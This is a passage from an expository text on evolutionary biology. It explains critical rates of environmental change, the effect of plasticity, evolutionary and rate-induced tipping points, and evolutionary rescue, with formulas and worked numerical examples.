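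When *p* is close to 1, a small error in measuring it causes a large error in the limit. A *p* of 0.90 multiplies the limit by ten and a *p* of 0.95 by twenty. The Wytham great tits respond by about 5 days per degree and the caterpillars by 5.3, which gives a *p* of 0.94 and a factor of 18. If the tits' true response were 5.2 days, the factor would be 53. By this formula, plasticity this strong greatly raises the limit, but field data can't determine precisely by how much.

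Plasticity in the wrong direction makes *p* negative and lowers the critical rate. If individuals respond to warming by shifting their trait in the opposite direction to the optimum, and a quarter as far, the critical rate falls by a fifth.

### Where plasticity stops helping

Plasticity may lower a population's maximum growth rate, for example because organisms have to build and maintain the means to sense their surroundings. In the formula, the critical rate is proportional to the square root of the maximum growth rate. If a *p* of 0.8 halved the example population's maximum growth rate, the critical rate would still be 3.5 times as high as without plasticity. The growth rate would have to fall by 96% to cancel the benefit. With a *p* of 0.1, a fall of 19% is enough. Kopp and Matuszewski note that such losses can also reverse the benefit at high levels of plasticity, which would happen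 if they rise steeply as the response gets stronger.

Unreliable cues, like the early-spring temperatures that the Dutch great tits use, are a more serious problem. If the cue is wrong, the whole population shifts its trait by the wrong amount, and a stronger response makes the error larger. In the next table, the example population uses a cue with random errors. If an individual responded fully to the cue, these errors alone would make its trait deviate from the optimum with a standard deviation of 6 units.

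| Fraction supplied by plasticity, *p* | Critical rate, perfect cue | Critical rate, unreliable cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | none: the population declines even without a trend |

With the unreliable cue, the limit is highest when *p* is about 0.7. Kopp and Matuszewski describe the same pattern in Reed and colleagues' model of a randomly fluctuating environment, where plasticity reduced the risk of extinction unless the response exceeded a level set by the cue's reliability.

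A once-reliable cue can also stop predicting the conditions in which selection acts. According to *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* (2012), plasticity can then make it harder for a population to persist. Weaker plasticity would be safer in such an environment, and it evolved in the long-term laboratory experiment reported in *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments* (2020). A wild population might still not lose its plasticity in time, because that too requires genetic change.

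The formula also assumes that individuals keep responding at the same rate however far the environment moves. But as Marshall and colleagues point out, these responses evolved under the conditions a species' ancestors normally experienced. In an extreme environment, the response may weaken or stop. Suppose the optimum moves at 0.20 per generation and plasticity supplies 80% of the change. The limit is then 0.40, so the population is at half its critical rate and loses only a quarter of its growth rate. If the response to further warming drops by half, *p* falls to 0.4 and the limit to 0.13. The same rate of 0.20 is now too fast for the population. Because plasticity had supplied most of the change until then, the population has evolved little that could help it.

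Plasticity itself can evolve if individuals differ genetically in how strongly they respond to an environmental cue. Marshall and colleagues leave this evolution out of their model. They regard their results as a worst case because populations should tolerate faster change when plasticity evolves. Their argument depends on the cue remaining useful, since selection for a stronger response to a misleading cue would do harm.

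### From generations to years

Dividing the critical rate by the generation time, *T*, gives the limit per year. If the example population breeds once a year and then dies, it can follow an optimum that moves by up to 0.08 per year. With a generation time of ten years and the same growth per generation, its limit is 0.008 per year.

If two species have the same maximum growth rate per year, the difference is smaller. A longer generation then gives the population more growth per generation, which partly makes up for the delay. Writing *r* for the maximum growth rate per year, the limit per year is

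$$\frac{k_c}{T} = \sigma_g^2\sqrt{\frac{2r}{VT}}$$

so a tenfold longer generation lowers the limit by a factor of about three. But long-lived species usually also have lower growth rates, and the two disadvantages multiply. Murray and colleagues compiled values for three birds, using the age at first breeding for *T*. The last column of the table compares the yearly limits that would follow if the species differed in nothing else.

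| Species | Maximum growth rate per year | *T* (years) | Relative limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common gull | 0.12 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Great tit | 0.49 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Song sparrow | 0.77 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

The song sparrow's growth rate comes from another species, the rock sparrow, so the ratios are rough. The estimated genetic variance for laying date is also 2.7 times as high in the song sparrow as in the gull. Including this difference would widen the gap between their limits to nearly thirteenfold, if selection is equally strong in both.

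Long-lived species may nevertheless look safe for longer. At twice the critical rate, the example population's delay of 43 generations is 43 years for an annual species and 430 years for one with a ten-year generation. By then, it may be much too late to slow the environmental change that caused the decline.

### Sexual and asexual populations

The basic formula doesn't account for how individuals reproduce. Earlier theory treated sexual and asexual populations as differing mainly in how much genetic variance they have. Garnier, Cotto and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to a changing environment*, modelled inheritance directly. In their model, asexual offspring have their parent's trait plus a small random mutation. Sexual offspring are scattered around the average of their two parents, with a fixed spread, as if very many genes each had a tiny effect. This scheme for sexual inheritance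 is known as the infinitesimal model and goes back to R. A. Fisher in 1918.

In the sexual model, the mixing of genes holds the population's variance nearly constant, and the critical rate is close to the basic formula. In the asexual model, nothing except selection limits how far the descendants of different individuals can diverge. Weak selection therefore lets the variance grow in proportion to √*V*, which cancels *V* in the basic formula, as in Lynch and colleagues' plankton model. With time measured so that each individual gives birth on average once per unit, the critical rate is

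$$k_c = \sigma_m\sqrt{2\,r_{max}}$$

where σm is the standard deviation of the mutations' effects. Garnier and colleagues show that, as long as mutations add little variance, the shape of the fitness curve makes no difference to this limit either, although it strongly affects the limit for sexual populations.

How often large mutations occur does matter in the asexual model. Garnier and colleagues compared several distributions of mutation effects with the same variance. The lag was smaller and mean fitness higher when most mutations were tiny and a few were large, especially under fast change. Huang and Waxman (2025), in *Effective decoupling of mutations and the resulting loss of biodiversity*, found that a very large asexual population adapts through mutations of larger effect when the environment changes faster, though they did not model extinction.

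### The leading edge of an asexual population

These asexual results assume an infinite population, in which every trait value exists at some frequency, however low. In *Failure of the fittest*, Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026) show that this assumption makes the limit much too high for asexual populations of realistic size. They simulated individuals that give birth, mutate and die, with a carrying capacity *K*, the number the environment can support. Sexual populations closely followed the infinite-population prediction, but asexual populations did so only up to a certain speed of environmental change, beyond which their numbers fell steeply.

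In an asexual population that tracks a moving optimum, the average individual's family line eventually dies out, because each mutation changes the trait only slightly and the optimum keeps moving away. Traced back far enough, the ancestry of the individuals alive today leads to an ancestor that was at the optimum. The few individuals far ahead of the mean therefore produce the whole future population. The faster the optimum moves, the further the mean lags behind it and the rarer these individuals become, until a finite population no longer contains any.

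Hall and colleagues measure the trait in units that make the width of selection equal to 1, and an individual at the optimum in an uncrowded population has a growth rate of 1. To a first approximation, the population loses the optimal trait at the first of these speeds, and an infinite population would die out at the second:

$$k_{loss} \approx \sqrt{2\,\sigma_m^3 \ln K}, \qquad k_{\infty} \approx \sqrt{2\,\sigma_m^2}$$

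With mutation effects of 0.01 and a carrying capacity of 10,000, the first speed is about 0.0043 and the second about 0.0141, so the population loses its best-adapted line at 30% of the speed that an infinite population could survive. At the first speed, the mean is 0.43 units behind the optimum. The traits have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the optimum is 4.3 standard deviations ahead of the mean, where the bell curve is about one ten-thousandth as high as at its peak. Yet the formula for population size still gives about 90% of the carrying capacity, so counting the population would give little sign of the problem.

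Beyond this speed, the best-adapted individual is itself behind the optimum, and the population descends from individuals like it. Hall and colleagues split the lag load into two parts. The "move load" is the usual cost of following a moving optimum. The "loss load" is the additional cost of having no individual at the optimum:

$$\text{loss load} \approx \frac{z^2}{2} + 1.17\,(2z\sigma_m)^{2/3}$$

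Here *z* is the distance between the optimum and the best-adapted individual. If that individual is half a unit behind the optimum, the loss load is about 0.18, or 18% of the maximum growth rate, in addition to the move load.

A larger population helps little, because the first speed depends on the logarithm of the carrying capacity, *K*. Raising *K* from 10,000 to one million increases that speed only from 0.0043 to 0.0053. With such small mutations, the two speeds would meet only in a population of about 10⁴³ individuals. Larger mutations help much more. If their effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, the speeds meet at a *K* of about 22,000.

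The population loses the optimal trait at the first speed and goes extinct at some higher speed. Hall and colleagues have no simple formula for the extinction speed because it depends on rare events at the leading edge. When they took the position of the best-adapted individual from the simulations, their equation predicted population size almost perfectly. Predicting that position from theory worked less well because it requires the average size of each step forward, which they know only roughly.

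The effect also depends on mutations being frequent and small. In simulations with the rarer, larger mutations that Bürger used in 1999, his prediction of mean fitness still held, even after the population had lost its best genotype. When Hall and colleagues made mutations 25 times as frequent and reduced their variance to a hundredth, fitness fell below the prediction. With large mutations, an ordinary individual can have offspring beyond the leading edge, so the population does not depend on the few individuals there. The early collapse should therefore mainly threaten asexual organisms with large genomes, in which small mutations are very common.

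Sexual populations avoid this dependence because two parents can combine their genes, so descendants of ordinary individuals can reach the front. But the close match between simulation and theory for sexual populations relies on the infinitesimal model. Bürger and Lynch found that, with a limited number of genes, chance changes in genetic variance drove sexual populations extinct sooner, and at slower rates of environmental change, than the simple formula predicts.

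## Why a population can collapse suddenly under steady change

In the basic model, the selection gradient, *L*/*V*, grows without limit as the lag increases. The lag therefore settles at every speed of environmental change, even above the critical rate, once selection is strong enough for the population to evolve as fast as the optimum moves.

Osmond and Klausmeier (2017), in *An evolutionary tipping point in a changing environment*, pointed out that all earlier predictions of critical rates had in effect assumed this shape of fitness curve. If selection instead weakens far from the optimum, there is a maximum speed at which the mean trait can evolve. When the optimum moves faster than that, the lag grows without limit. The speed at which this starts is the evolutionary tipping point, and a population can reach it while it is still growing well.

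### A limit to the strength of selection

The basic model's bell-shaped fitness curve also flattens far from the optimum, but selection depends on proportional differences in fitness, which keep increasing with distance under this curve. In the example population (width of selection 25), an individual 2 units from the optimum leaves 6% fewer offspring than one at 1 unit, while an individual at 11 units leaves 34% fewer than one at 10.

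Real organisms may not follow this pattern. *Ecological limits to evolutionary rescue* (Klausmeier, Osmond and colleagues, 2020) considers a species in which a poor match to the environment lowers the birth rate but not the death rate. Because the birth rate cannot fall below zero, once an individual is so badly suited that it hardly reproduces, being slightly worse suited makes almost no difference, and selection is weak.

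To see the effect, replace the example's lag load of $L^2/50$ with

$$1 - e^{-L^2/50}$$

and keep the genetic variance at 0.4 and the maximum growth rate at 0.5. For simplicity, the curve applies directly to the population's mean. Near the optimum the two versions are almost the same. At a lag of 3 the load is 0.165 instead of 0.18. At a lag of 10 it is 0.86 instead of 2, and it never exceeds 1, so even the worst-adapted population has a growth rate of −0.5, or 0.61 surviving offspring per individual.

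The mean trait now moves each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = 0.4 \times \frac{L}{25}\,e^{-L^2/50}$$

The distance the mean moves per generation rises with the lag up to *L* = 5, where it reaches 0.0485, and then falls. It is 0.022 at a lag of 10 and 0.003 at a lag of 15. The fastest change the population can track is therefore about 0.049 per generation, compared with a critical rate of 0.08 in the basic model.

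| Rate of change, *k* | Steady lag, basic model | Steady lag, flattening curve | Growth rate, flattening curve | Lag beyond which it runs away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 0.47 | 10.3 |
| 0.03 | 1.88 | 2.04 | 0.42 | 8.8 |
| 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.99 | 0.34 | 7.3 |
| 0.045 | 2.81 | 3.70 | 0.26 | 6.4 |
| 0.048 | 3.00 | 4.49 | 0.17 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 3.13 | none | falls to −0.5 | always runs away |

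Just below the tipping point, the growth rate is still about +0.11, so the average individual leaves 1.11 surviving offspring, whereas growth is zero at the ordinary critical rate. In the basic model, the limit could be estimated by measuring the growth rate at several speeds of environmental change and extending the trend to zero. With the flattening curve, this method would overestimate the limit, because the steady state disappears before growth reaches zero.

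Which limit comes first depends on the population. If *M* is the largest possible load (1 in the example), the tipping point is

$$k_{tip} = \sigma_g^2\sqrt{\frac{M}{eV}}$$

where *e* is 2.718. The maximum growth rate does not appear in this formula. Doubling it raises the critical rate of the basic model but leaves the tipping point at 0.049. If the maximum growth rate were only 0.3, growth would reach zero first, at a speed of 0.047, and the population would have an ordinary critical rate. If it were above 1, the lag could run away without killing the population, because even the worst-adapted individuals would replace themselves.

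It is uncertain how common such curves are in nature. Klausmeier and colleagues write that there is little evidence about the shape of fitness curves far from the optimum. In the example, the two versions would be hard to tell apart by measuring individuals within three units of the optimum, although one limit is 40% lower than the other. Garnier and colleagues cite work suggesting that selection on the timing of seasonal events, the kind of trait involved in climate adaptation, deviates strongly from the standard shape. Klausmeier and colleagues propose moving populations to new sites and manipulating their conditions to see how organisms fare when they are badly adapted.

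### A long calm before the collapse

Suppose the optimum moves at 0.05 per generation, only 3% faster than the tipping point, and the population starts at the optimum. The lag grows quickly at first, then more and more slowly. Around a lag of 5, the mean trait moves almost as fast as the optimum, and the lag grows by only 0.0015 per generation. The lag takes more than 600 generations to rise from 4.5 to 5.5. The population's growth rate stays positive throughout that time, and a biologist who measured the lag would probably conclude that it had settled.

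Growth reaches zero after about 1,280 generations, when the mean trait lags the optimum by 5.9. By then selection is weakening, so the mean trait evolves more slowly while the optimum keeps moving. A population of 1,000 at that point would shrink to one individual in about 180 generations. At a speed of 0.06, growth reaches zero after about 300 generations, and the same decline takes about 90. In the basic model, the population would survive indefinitely at either speed.

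*Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* reports a similar pattern in its model of gradual extinction. Although the causes are gradual, fitness falls rapidly just before a population dies out, as though a catastrophe had struck a stable population. Paleontologists and conservation biologists therefore can't infer from an abrupt decline that the environment changed abruptly.

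### The lag beyond which a population cannot recover

Below the tipping point, the mean trait can match the speed of the optimum at two lags, which are 3.0 and 7.3 at a speed of 0.04. The smaller lag is stable, because a population that falls a little further behind comes under stronger selection and catches up. The larger lag is unstable, because a population that falls slightly further behind comes under weaker selection, evolves more slowly and never catches up.

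A population's history therefore matters as well as the current speed of change. Suppose the optimum has been moving at 0.04 and the lag has settled at 3.0. Then the optimum suddenly shifts by 5 units, perhaps because a new predator arrives, and the lag rises to 8.0. The population could previously tolerate an optimum moving at 0.04, but now the lag keeps growing at that speed. Slowing the change to 0.036 would only hold the lag at 8.0, where the average individual leaves 0.80 offspring. Even if the optimum stopped moving, the population would shrink to about 1/450 of its size before it could grow again.

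A population can also shrink severely without reaching the unstable lag. If the shift took the lag to only 6.5, the population would eventually return to its steady lag, but it would lose 98% of its members on the way. In the basic model, the lag always returns to its steady value if the population survives long enough.

In Garnier and colleagues' simulations of their sexual model, populations that started closer to the optimum than the unstable lag settled at the stable lag, while the lag of those that started further away grew without limit. Klausmeier and colleagues consider tipping points a problem for conservation for this reason, and because they are hard to detect beforehand. Once a population has passed one, slowing the environmental change may not help it recover.

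### Why asexual populations behave differently

The asexual model of Garnier and colleagues has no unstable lag. As long as the optimum moves more slowly than the tipping speed, the population settles at the same steady lag whatever its starting lag. That steady lag grows without bound as the optimum's speed approaches the tipping speed, whereas in the sexual model it stays bounded and then suddenly ceases to exist.

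Genetic variance explains the difference. In the sexual model it stays nearly constant, so a weaker gradient means slower evolution. In the asexual model, family lines spread out when selection weakens, and the variance rises just enough to make up for the weaker gradient. A sharp rise in trait variance would therefore be a warning sign in an asexual population, but a sexual population would show hardly any rise.

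Asexual populations are also less likely to collapse while still growing well, because the shape of the fitness curve hardly affects their lag load. With a maximum growth rate of 0.5 and a maximum load of 1, growth declines smoothly as the environment changes faster, and reaches zero at 71% of the speed at which the lag would grow without limit. The population therefore dies out at an ordinary critical rate. This holds only for an infinite population, because finite ones face the lower limits that Hall and colleagues found.

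### When crowding keeps selection strong

A tipping point can also arise from crowding, even if the fitness curve does not flatten. Klausmeier and colleagues describe a model in which crowding and a poor match to the environment both raise the death rate, and each strengthens the other's effect. A badly adapted individual is then especially likely to die in a dense population, so selection is strong, the lag stays small, and the population stays dense. If numbers fall for any reason, selection weakens, the lag grows, and numbers fall further. They call this an "existential crisis".

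Here the tipping point lies above the ordinary critical rate. With the parameter values used, the formula that ignores crowding gives a critical rate of 1.34, but the full equations allow a dense population to persist at rates up to 2.24. At that upper limit, the population still has 44% of the numbers it would have in a constant environment. Between the two rates, a population survives only if it never becomes small. An epidemic that killed most of its members could therefore drive it extinct, even if the environment kept changing at the same speed. When crowding and poor adaptation both reduce births instead, strong crowding weakens selection, and the model has no such tipping point.

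Populations with several life stages can also have tipping points, even when the fitness curve for each stage has the standard shape. As the lag grows, the stage that matters most for population growth changes, which can weaken selection overall.

### Rate-induced tipping

The collapse of a population that cannot follow its optimum is an example of rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change too fast for a system to follow a stable state that still exists. If someone slides a bowl slowly across a table, a ball inside stays at the bottom, but a hard jerk throws the ball out, even though the bowl still has a bottom. The more familiar kind of tipping, called bifurcation-induced, occurs when conditions pass a level at which the stable state disappears or becomes unstable.

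Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Rate-induced collapse in evolutionary systems*, connect this idea with evolution. Their model combines a standard fitness curve with a minimum viable population size, below which numbers fall to zero. When they move the optimum from 5 to 8 over 1,200 time steps, the population declines, adapts and recovers, but when the same move takes 1,000 steps, it dies out. A thriving population would be stable at the new optimum in both cases. They conclude that failed evolutionary rescue and rate-induced extinction are the same event. A second model, in which individual agents reproduce, compete and invest in a shared resource, also had a clear threshold speed.

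Several other studies find rate-induced collapse without evolution. Vanselow, Wieczorek and Feudel (2019), in *When very slow is too fast*, modelled a predator and its prey while the prey's habitat gradually deteriorated. The two species can coexist stably at every fixed level of habitat quality in the range studied. Yet when quality declined slightly faster than a critical rate, the prey collapsed to very low numbers. That critical rate was slower than the slowest process in the model, so a population can collapse even when its environment changes slowly compared with the lives of its members. Arnscheidt and Rothman mention later work in which the predator's evolution prevents such a collapse.

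Hennessy, Popović and Sattar (2026), in *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction*, found a flaw in the 2019 model. Its extinct state is unstable, so after the collapse both species return from unrealistically low numbers, unless random events finish them off first. Hennessy and colleagues added a threshold density below which the prey dies out, known as a strong Allee effect, which made the extinction permanent. They also derived an approximate critical rate:

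$$r_{crit} \approx \frac{(1-a)(2-a)}{2}\,\delta$$

Here *a* is the prey's threshold density as a fraction of its density when the two species coexist. The habitat is measured by the inverse of the number of prey it can support, and δ is how far this value starts from the point where coexistence becomes unstable. With *a* = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the critical rate is about 0.019. In the paper's examples, both species survive when the habitat changes at a rate of 0.01, and both die out at 0.03. Halving δ halves the critical rate, so a system that starts close to instability can collapse under very slow change.

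The usual test of stability holds conditions fixed and checks whether the system recovers from a small disturbance. Hennessy and colleagues note that this test cannot detect rate-induced tipping. The coexisting species would pass the test at every habitat quality they encounter, including the one at which they collapse.

### How far conditions move

In most of the models so far, the optimum moves forever. If change eventually stops, the total distance the optimum moves matters as well as its speed. In the example with the flattening curve, growth is positive at any lag below 5.9, so the population keeps growing through a total shift of less than 5.9 units, however fast it happens.

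Arnscheidt and Rothman's model behaves in the same way. Over periods much shorter than the roughly 500 time steps that evolution takes, the population dies out if the optimum moves by more than about 1.1 units, almost regardless of speed. Over longer periods evolution can compensate, and the population survives if the optimum moves more slowly than a critical speed, which no longer varies with the length of the period.

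Barker, Fleurantin and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat*, found such a displacement threshold in a model of a species that follows its habitat by dispersing but does not evolve. The habitat is a strip 25 units wide that speeds up, slows down and stops at an equally suitable new location. Individuals spread out at random, and populations below a threshold density die out. If the habitat moves less than about 30 units, slightly more than its own width, the species survives at any speed of movement because enough individuals reach the new location for the population to grow there. Beyond that distance, the population dies out if the habitat moves faster than a critical speed.

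They prove that a species in this kind of model always has a rate-induced tipping point if the habitat moves far enough. The sharp threshold at 30 and the single critical speed come from simulations of one case. They write that in other cases the outcome might switch between survival and extinction more than once as the speed increases.

Evolution lets a population survive a larger environmental change, but only up to a second limit, beyond which slowing the change no longer helps. Klausmeier and colleagues give an example in which the environment moves from 0 to a new value, and even perfectly adapted individuals do worse the further it moves. Without evolution, the population can survive up to a value of 0.69. With unlimited time to adapt, it can survive up to 1.33, beyond which no available trait value is good enough. The speed of change decides the outcome only between these two limits.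 When the final value was 1, a population with a genetic variance of 1 remained abundant throughout, but one with a variance of 0.01 fell to such low numbers that chance could have eliminated it.

### Whether slowing the change helps

Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*, reach a pessimistic conclusion about slowing environmental change. They simulated ten real networks of plants and their pollinators, from places such as Argentina, Denmark and Greenland, and left evolution out of the simulations. In each network, they raised the pollinators' death rate steadily, at different speeds. For each speed, they counted how many of 100,000 random starting states ended in collapse. All of these states would have led to survival if the death rate had not risen.

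In all ten networks, the probability of collapse rose steeply as soon as the speed exceeded zero and then levelled off. They fitted it with the formula

$$\Phi = B\,e^{-C\,\Delta\kappa/r}$$

where *r* is the speed, Δκ is the total rise in the death rate, and *B* and *C* are constants for each network. *B* is the probability of collapse when the change is almost instantaneous, and it ranges from 0.07 to 0.88. For the most vulnerable network, with 21 plant and 45 pollinator species in Argentina, the formula gives these values:

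| Speed, *r* | Duration of the change | Probability of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 18 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 180 | practically zero |

Slowing the change tenfold from the fastest speed hardly helps prevent tipping. Panahi and colleagues conclude that only a speed of "practically zero" avoids it, and that merely slowing the change may not always be effective.

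Panahi and colleagues' result depends on their use of random starting states. Many of these are far from equilibrium and so close to collapse that a small change in conditions is enough to cause it. A network that starts at its equilibrium can have a definite critical speed of change, below which it is safe from collapse. They defend using random states by arguing that droughts and other disturbances often keep real ecosystems away from equilibrium.

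"Practically zero" is also less extreme than it sounds. In the formula, Δκ/*r* is the duration of the change, so the risk falls exponentially as the change takes longer. At the death rates in the Argentine network, a pollinator lives for a little over one time unit on average. Spreading the change over about 15 pollinator lifetimes reduces the risk of collapse from 88% to 10%, and spreading it over 50 reduces it to less than 0.1%. Slowing the change has little effect only if the change still finishes within a lifetime or two.

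## Evolutionary rescue after an abrupt change

A population that shrinks after a single jump in the optimum can recover if it adapts before its numbers run out.

### What counts as evolutionary rescue

If road salt builds up in a lake until the water fleas no longer replace themselves, their numbers might fall for a year and then recover. This recovery is evolutionary rescue if salt-tolerant variants spread through the population and it would have died out without them.

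The same fall and rise could have other causes. Each flea may have adjusted its physiology to the salt within its own lifetime, which is rescue by plasticity. Rain may have flushed out the salt, in which case the fleas tolerate it no better than before. Or a stream may have carried in enough fleas from elsewhere to make up for the deaths, which biologists call demographic rescue. *Genetic Rescue* (Beheregaray, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of plants that cannot pollinate themselves, in which a large influx of individuals held off extinction in very small populations even without new genetic variation.

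Genetic rescue is an increase in fitness that comes from new genetic variation. Conservationists usually attempt it by moving animals from a diverse population into a small, inbred one, and the benefit should exceed what the newcomers add by their numbers alone. The benefit may be temporary, as in the lynx of the Dinaric Mountains, which descend from animals reintroduced in the 1970s. Immigrants recently raised their genetic diversity, but according to a model that Beheregaray and colleagues describe, inbreeding will return to critical levels within 45 years.

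*Maintaining Local Adaptation Is Key for Evolutionary Rescue and Long‐Term Persistence* (Baiotto and Guzman, 2025) distinguishes evolutionary rescue from genetic rescue by the problem each addresses. Evolutionary rescue is a response to a changed environment and usually happens without human help. Genetic rescue relieves problems such as an accumulation of harmful genes, and often involves people. The distinction is less clear if immigrants to the salty lake happen to carry genes for salt tolerance.

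### The race between decline and adaptation

Gomulkiewicz and Holt modelled the race between decline and adaptation in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995). The example population from the earlier sections (genetic variance 0.4, width of selection 25, maximum growth rate 0.5) shows how it works. Because the optimum no longer moves, the lag shrinks by 1.6% of its current value each generation:

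$$L_t = L_0\left(1-\frac{\sigma_g^2}{V}\right)^t$$

The population can replace itself at any lag up to 5 standard deviations, so a jump of that size or less causes no decline. After a jump of 6, the growth rate is 0.5 − 36/50, or −0.22, and the average individual leaves 0.80 offspring. The lag takes 12 generations to fall below 5, and by then 28% of the population is left. Numbers then rise, giving a U-shaped curve of population size over time, and without crowding they would pass their original level about 26 generations after the jump.

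| Jump | Offspring per individual at first | Generations of decline | Share left at the lowest point | Left of 10,000 | Left of ten million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 12 | 28% | 2,800 | 2.8 million |
| 7 | 0.62 | 21 | 0.9% | 92 | 92,000 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 30 | 0.0045% | none | 450 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 37 | 0.000004% | none | none |

A larger jump does damage in two ways, because the population shrinks faster and also has further to go before it can grow. If time runs continuously instead of in whole generations, the lowest point has a simple formula:

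$$\frac{N_{min}}{N_0} = \exp\!\left[-\frac{r_{max}V}{2\sigma_g^2}\left(x^2-1-2\ln x\right)\right], \qquad x = \frac{L_0}{L_c}$$

Here *x* is the jump divided by the critical lag of 5. The formula gives 31% for a jump of 6 and 0.006% for a jump of 8. These values are slightly higher than those in the table because the formula has the lag start to shrink immediately instead of after the first generation.

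The formula never reaches zero, but chance variation in births and deaths can wipe out a real population once only a few dozen individuals are left. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore set a critical size of about 10 to 100 individuals and compared how long the population takes to fall to that size with how long it takes to adapt through selection. If the critical size is 100, a population of 10,000 survives a jump of up to just under 7, and one of ten million survives a jump of up to about 8.2.

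So a thousandfold larger population can survive an abrupt change that is 1.2 standard deviations larger. Under a steady trend above the critical rate, greater numbers only delay extinction. If the population shrinks by a quarter each generation, one that starts a thousand times larger lasts about 25 generations longer and then also dies out. After an abrupt change, the population loses a certain share of its members before the decline stops, so its initial size determines whether any are left to recover.

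Higher genetic variance shortens the decline. With a variance of 0.8 instead of 0.4 and the same maximum growth rate, a jump of 8 would leave 0.6% of the population, so 57 of 10,000 individuals would remain instead of none. Plasticity can have a larger effect. If individuals immediately shift their traits by 2 of the 8 units, leaving a jump of 6 for evolution to cover, the share that remains at a variance of 0.4 rises from 0.0045% to 28%. If they shift by 3 units, plasticity alone prevents any decline.

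These numbers depend on the bell-shaped fitness curve. With the flattening curve from the previous section, a jump of 8 leaves about 1 in 450 individuals, far more than in the table, because the load never exceeds 1, so the population shrinks more slowly. The calculation also holds the genetic variance constant, which is optimistic for a population that spends many generations at a few hundred individuals or fewer.

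### Rescue by a single mutation

Evolutionary rescue sometimes requires a change in only one gene. Insects, for example, can become resistant to the insecticide cyclodiene through a change in a few genes, perhaps only one. Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, calculated how often such a mutation arrives before the population goes extinct.

Suppose a population of *N*₀ individuals shrinks by a fraction *d* each generation after the environment changes. A mutation arises at a rate *u* per individual per generation, and the number of carriers grows by a fraction *g* each generation. In generation *t*, *N*₀(1 − *d*)*ᵗ* individuals lack the mutation. Summed over all generations, this comes to *N*₀/*d* individuals, so the mutation arises *N*₀*u*/*d* times on average before the population is gone.

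Most of these mutants fail. A mutant that leaves 1.1 offspring on average may well leave none. Let π be the probability that its line survives. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent chance events, then the probability that the line dies out satisfies

$$1-\pi = e^{-(1+g)\pi}$$

and for small *g* the solution is about 2*g*. A mutant with 10% growth therefore has a chance of about 20% (17.6% exactly). The expected number of successful mutants is (*N*₀*u*/*d*) × 2*g*, and the probability of at least one is

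$$P = 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{2N_0\,u\,g}{d}\right)$$

With a mutation rate of one in a million and *g* and *d* both 0.1, a population of 100,000 has an 18% chance of surviving, and a population of one million has an 86% chance. If several genes could each supply a rescuing mutation, *u* is their combined mutation rate. For organisms with two copies of each gene, such as most animals, *N*₀ becomes 2*N*₀, as long as one copy of the mutation is enough for growth.

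If a rescue mutation arises, it usually does so early, because the number of new mutants falls along with the population. Half of all the mutations that will ever occur have occurred by the time the population has halved, which takes about seven generations in the example.

Harsher stress usually makes *d* larger and *g* smaller. In the next table, the population starts with a million individuals, and the mutation always adds 0.2 to the growth rate.

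| Decline without the mutation, *d* | Growth with the mutation, *g* | Probability of rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 86% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 49% |
| 0.18 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 0 | none |

Chevin and Bridle conclude from models of this kind that new mutations can rescue a population only over a fairly narrow range of stress. Below that range the population persists without evolving, and above it the population dies out regardless. The range is even narrower if fewer mutations can rescue the population under harsher stress.

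A rescued population still comes close to extinction. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, calculated its average size over time when the rescuing variant is present in a few copies at the start. Lines that survive tend to be those that were lucky in their first generations, so they grow as if they had begun with 1/(2*g*) copies instead of one, which is five copies in the example. The average population reaches its lowest point after

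$$t_{min} = \frac{\ln(2dN_0)}{g+d}$$

generations. For the population of a million, that is 61 generations, when about 4,500 individuals are left, half of them carriers. This low point also costs the population much of its variation in other genes.

Crowding can raise or lower the probability of rescue. In Orr and Unckless's 2008 simulations, it lowered the probability because most mutants arise early, when the population is still large and a mutant has little room to grow. Chevin and Bridle describe how it could instead raise the probability, when the decline of the ordinary type frees resources that help a rare mutant establish itself.

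Farmers want to prevent this kind of rescue. Madgwick, Tunstall and Kanitz (2024), in *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides*, modelled a pest that can double its numbers each generation when uncrowded. If a pesticide kills less than half of the pests, they settle at lower numbers and keep producing resistant mutants until one spreads. If it kills two thirds, they decline towards extinction. With the paper's standard values of ten million pests and one resistance mutation per hundred million individuals, an average of only about 0.25 such mutations would occur before the pests died out.

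Madgwick and colleagues find a sharp transition between conditions where extinction is impossible and conditions where it is very likely. They also find that a stronger pesticide can delay resistance on average, because it leaves fewer pests to mutate. This supports eradicating a local population where that is feasible, but the model leaves out immigration, which could bring in resistant pests from neighbouring fields.

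### Variants that are already there

A population may already contain the variant it needs when the environment changes. If a fraction *p*₀ of individuals carry it, there are *N*₀*p*₀ copies at the start, and each has the same chance of about 2*g*. The total probability of rescue becomes

$$P = 1-\exp\!\left[-2N_0\,g\left(p_0+\frac{u}{d}\right)\right]$$

Rescue is more likely to come from standing variation than from new mutations when *p*₀ is greater than *u*/*d*. In the example, *u*/*d* is one in 100,000. A single carrier in the population of 100,000 therefore contributes as much to rescue as all future mutations combined, and raises the probability of survival from 18% to 33%.

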